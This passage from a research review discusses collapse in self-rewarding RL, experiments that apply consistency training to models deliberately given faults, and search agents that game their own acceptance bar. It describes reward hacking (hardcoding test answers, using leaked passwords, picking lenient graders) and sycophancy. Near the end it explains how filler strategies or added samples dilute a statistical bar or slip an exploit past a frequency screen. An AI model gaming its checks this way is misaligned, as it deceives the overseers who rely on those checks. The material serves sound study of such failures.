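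The theorem assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. If so, the model would end up giving each training problem its initial majority answer. Its accuracy on those problems would equal that of the original model's majority vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single sample. The theorem therefore predicts a plateau and cannot by itself explain why a model would start giving the same answer to every problem. For that to happen, the majority answers have to change, and training on one problem can change the answers to others through the shared weights. He et al. checked the assumption only on problems trained one at a time, where one problem's training cannot affect another's answers.

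Their experiments with different amounts of data fit this explanation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, using 32 problems per step. Training on 512 or more problems caused a collapse, but training on 32 or 128 did not. With 32 problems, the model trains on each one 600 times and can learn a separate answer to each. With 16,384, it trains on most of them only once, so a habit that works on any problem is more useful. Measured by KL divergence, the policy trained on 512 problems also moved about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32.

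In another test, the majority answers to nearly all of the 32 training problems were wrong, yet training on them still improved accuracy on separate competition problems. Early gains are therefore weak evidence that the majority answers are correct. Some of the improvement may come from making the model generally more decisive.

The timing of the collapse also depends on the model. He et al. recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards matched those that true answers would have given. That step ranged from 34 to 383 across seven models. Models that took longer to collapse generally gained more from ordinary training on true answers, so a short run that ends in collapse can help a developer choose a model for ordinary training.

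### Preventing or delaying the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, with correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labeled set was enough to choose the stopping point. They could not have used the reward for this, because it kept rising.

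They also took the labels from the original model's majority votes and kept them fixed. The policy could no longer earn a reward by changing the majority answer, and answering 1 earned a reward only on problems where the stored label was 1. Training was much more stable than with continually updated labels and reached about the same accuracy. But fixed labels preserve the original model's mistakes, including the one on the trap question.

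Fixed labels don't protect against every kind of collapse either. In a deliberately extreme test, He et al. drew eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates from those responses without drawing new ones. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on three sets of competition problems dropped to zero. Developers would not normally train this way, but the result is a reason to keep a labeled test set even when the training labels are fixed.

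#### Easier problems

When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, training did not collapse during three passes through the data. They could pick those problems without an answer key by choosing the ones on which the original model's sampled answers agreed most. Accuracy came close to that from training on the full dataset with true answers.

Hard problems are dangerous partly because a majority label always rewards some answer. If the model never solves a problem, every response scores zero under true labels, so the problem has no effect on the update. Training on majority labels would instead make the most common wrong answer more likely.

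Easy problems also give the model less to learn from. When each reward is compared with the average for the same problem, training pushes the model toward a majority answer with probability $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 when half the samples agree but 0.09 when 90% do. On the easy third, the average reward quickly settled near 0.9. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still cause a collapse, so training on easier problems may only delay it.

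#### Training the model before it rewards itself

In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved reliably under majority-vote rewards. To give Llama 3.2 3B similar preparation, the researchers trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. It then improved under majority-vote rewards, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning didn't produce this improvement, even after the same mathematical pretraining.

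#### Combining agreement with correctness

If the true answers are available, a developer can use agreement to supplement them. For example, a correct response could earn a reward equal to the share of fresh samples that agree with it, and a wrong response could earn nothing. A model that answers 1 to every question would then earn a reward only when 1 is correct.

The agreement term could reduce the reward for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time, and its fresh samples agree with a correct guess 25% of the time, so its average reward is about 0.06. A model that answers correctly 90% of the time on each attempt averages 0.81. Without the agreement term, the two would average 0.25 and 0.90, so the term reduces the guessing model's reward by a much larger proportion.

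A model that always picks option C gets a reward of 0.25 with or without the agreement term. Adding the term therefore discourages random guessing more than it discourages always picking the same option.

#### Verifying instead of voting

He et al. tried having the model verify each answer instead of counting matching answers. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, which is hard to do but easy to check. The model's verdicts became less accurate around step 200, apparently as the policy exploited mistakes in its own checking, and then recovered. True performance improved throughout. This is encouraging for tasks with such an easy check, but most tasks don't have one.

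### Consistency training on faulty models

Majority-vote rewards belong to a larger family of methods that train a model on some measure of its own consistency. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what these methods do to a model that already misbehaves. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults. Repeating this with different seeds for the smaller models gave 108 faulty models:

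- **Reward hacking:** The model learned tricks such as hardcoding test answers, using a leaked password and choosing the most lenient grader.
- **Emergent misalignment:** Fine-tuning on risky financial advice made the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- **Spurious correlation:** The model learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** After examples in which it confirmed users' correct arithmetic, the model also confirmed incorrect arithmetic.

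Five of the seven methods produced training examples from the faulty model's own answers. One chose the most confident of three answers, and another had a separate model rank answers produced by different decoding procedures. A third kept an answer only if it matched the answer in at least one of two other formats. The remaining two had the model revise its draft or attach a score to its answer. Only the method that compared formats tested agreement between answers.

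The last two methods used pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an added cue that tended to trigger the fault. Output matching trained the model to respond to the second prompt as it did to the first. Activation matching made the model's activations on the two prompts similar.

The table shows changes in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points. The final column is a control, described below.

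| Fault | Runs in which it became less common, all seven methods | Activation matching | Output matching | Self-training without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

Activation matching reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs but sycophancy in only two of 20. The method that compared answer formats, which is the closest to a resampling check, lowered reward hacking by an average of only 2 points and raised sycophancy by 4.

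#### Brittle faults and stable faults

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training weakens faults that vary with conditions and strengthens those that don't. Output matching illustrates why this might happen. If a fault appears on 80% of prompts with the cue and 10% of plain prompts, successful matching lowers the first rate toward 10%. If the fault appears on 90% of both, there is no difference for matching to reduce.

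As evidence, they compared the training answers that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model gave to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. But the sycophancy data consisted entirely of greatest-common-divisor problems, which may leave less room for varied answers, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Differences between two models also don't directly measure how stable a fault is within one model.

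Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it. For example, if the fault appears in 60% of answers in the top half by score and 40% of those in the bottom half, choosing the best of three raises the fault rate from 50% to 57.5%, because the chosen answer comes from the top half 87.5% of the time. In most of their data, though, the fault rate differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, so selection could explain only small changes.

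In the control, the faulty model generated one answer per prompt, always taking the most probable token, and was then trained on these answers without scoring or filtering. This alone reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Some of the improvement attributed to consistency therefore comes from training on the model's own answers. Such training doesn't explain the larger reductions, such as the average of 28 points when a separate model chose among different decoding procedures.

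The control barely changed the average rate of sycophancy, whereas four of the five answer-generating methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that selection or refinement causes the increase, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the averages. Only one method increased sycophancy significantly more than the control did, and that difference would not be significant after correcting for testing five methods. The control also reduced sycophancy in only 30% of its runs.

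#### Damage as another explanation

Activation and output matching may have large effects simply because they damage the model's general abilities. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, models trained with these methods scored about 28% and 26%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Models trained with the other methods averaged about 52% in the same table, but another table in the paper gives conflicting averages for them, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

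If matching badly damaged the models, they might reward hack less because they could no longer carry out the tricks, and agree with wrong arithmetic more often because they could no longer do the arithmetic. Damage could therefore produce both of the paper's most striking results even if the two faults were equally stable.

#### The conflict with earlier work on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues, who introduced activation matching in 2025, reported that consistency training helps stop sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. The earlier experiments used ordinary models, which usually respond well to plain prompts, so matching spread good behavior. The new experiments used models that were already sycophantic, so even their responses to plain prompts were often sycophantic.

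This explanation is plausible in general but doesn't fit the paper's own example. The plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the other prompt adds a user's wrong answer. The plain prompt contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so the response to it can hardly be sycophantic. The capability scores suggest that training may instead have damaged the model, but testing this would require repeating the experiment without such a loss of ability.

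The answer-generating methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned version. A developer who applies consistency training after instruction tuning may therefore see a much smaller increase.

#### A possible reversal in larger models

With the two 70-billion-parameter models, the five answer-generating methods made reward hacking more common in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. The same methods reduced emergent misalignment in all ten runs, by an average of 22 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may carry out exploits more coherently, making them stable enough for consistency training to reinforce.

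This is only weak evidence against assuming that reward hacking is always brittle, because each combination of model and method had only one run and both models belong to the same family. The agents described earlier that cheated on the same task in 80% of runs had a stable exploit, and consistency training would do little to remove it.

### A search that can see its acceptance rule

An acceptance rule can become a target even when no one trains the model on it. A search only has to know the rule and be able to affect the quantities in it. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, examined this in agents that look for profitable trading strategies. An agent proposes a strategy, tests it on past market data and uses the result to propose another. The best of many strategies is subject to the winner's curse. Analysts normally correct for this after the search, but Gençay put the correction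 inside it. The agent could accept a strategy only if its score exceeded

$$B=\sqrt{V}\,K(N)$$

where $N$ is the number of strategies tried so far, $V$ is the variance of their scores and $K(N)$ approximates the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The bar estimates the best score that luck alone would produce.

The agent can lower this bar by testing mediocre strategies. Suppose 100 scores average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, which puts the bar at 2.53. The agent then tests 100 more strategies that all score zero. $K$ rises to 2.77, but the standard deviation falls to 0.71, so the bar drops to 1.95. A strategy with a score of 2.2, which failed before, now passes.

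Gençay calls this variance dilution and proposes two defenses. The first sets a minimum for $V$ before the search begins. If the minimum in this example were 1, the bar would rise to 2.77 instead of falling. The second never lets the bar fall below its highest earlier value. This removes the reward for dilution, but an agent with a promising strategy still has a mild reason to test harmless filler instead of more varied strategies, which could raise the bar permanently.

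Of the 37 searches that used the bar, each with up to 100 candidates, 36 ended without an accepted strategy. All 16 searches without the bar reported one. On later market data, the selected strategies' returns were not clearly different from zero in any group of searches, so the bar changed what the agents reported without changing what they found. The bar may also have been stricter than necessary, because it counted all 100 candidates in a search even though they were so similar that they amounted to only six to eight independent strategies.

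A controlled stress test confirmed that filler can lower an undefended bar. In the ordinary searches, showing the corrected scores to the part of the agent that criticizes strategies also changed how many near-duplicates the agent tested. The number rose or fell depending on which version of the bar was in use, as the analysis of dilution would predict.

An even simpler version of this trick can defeat a frequency screen. Suppose the screen requires an answer to make up 0.5% of the samples, and an exploit appears once in 1,000. An agent that can add its own samples can raise the exploit's share to about 0.6% by adding five copies. Gençay's system rejects exact duplicates before testing them, but a frequency screen can't do that because it works by counting duplicates. The developer has to draw the samples separately and prevent the agent from adding to them.
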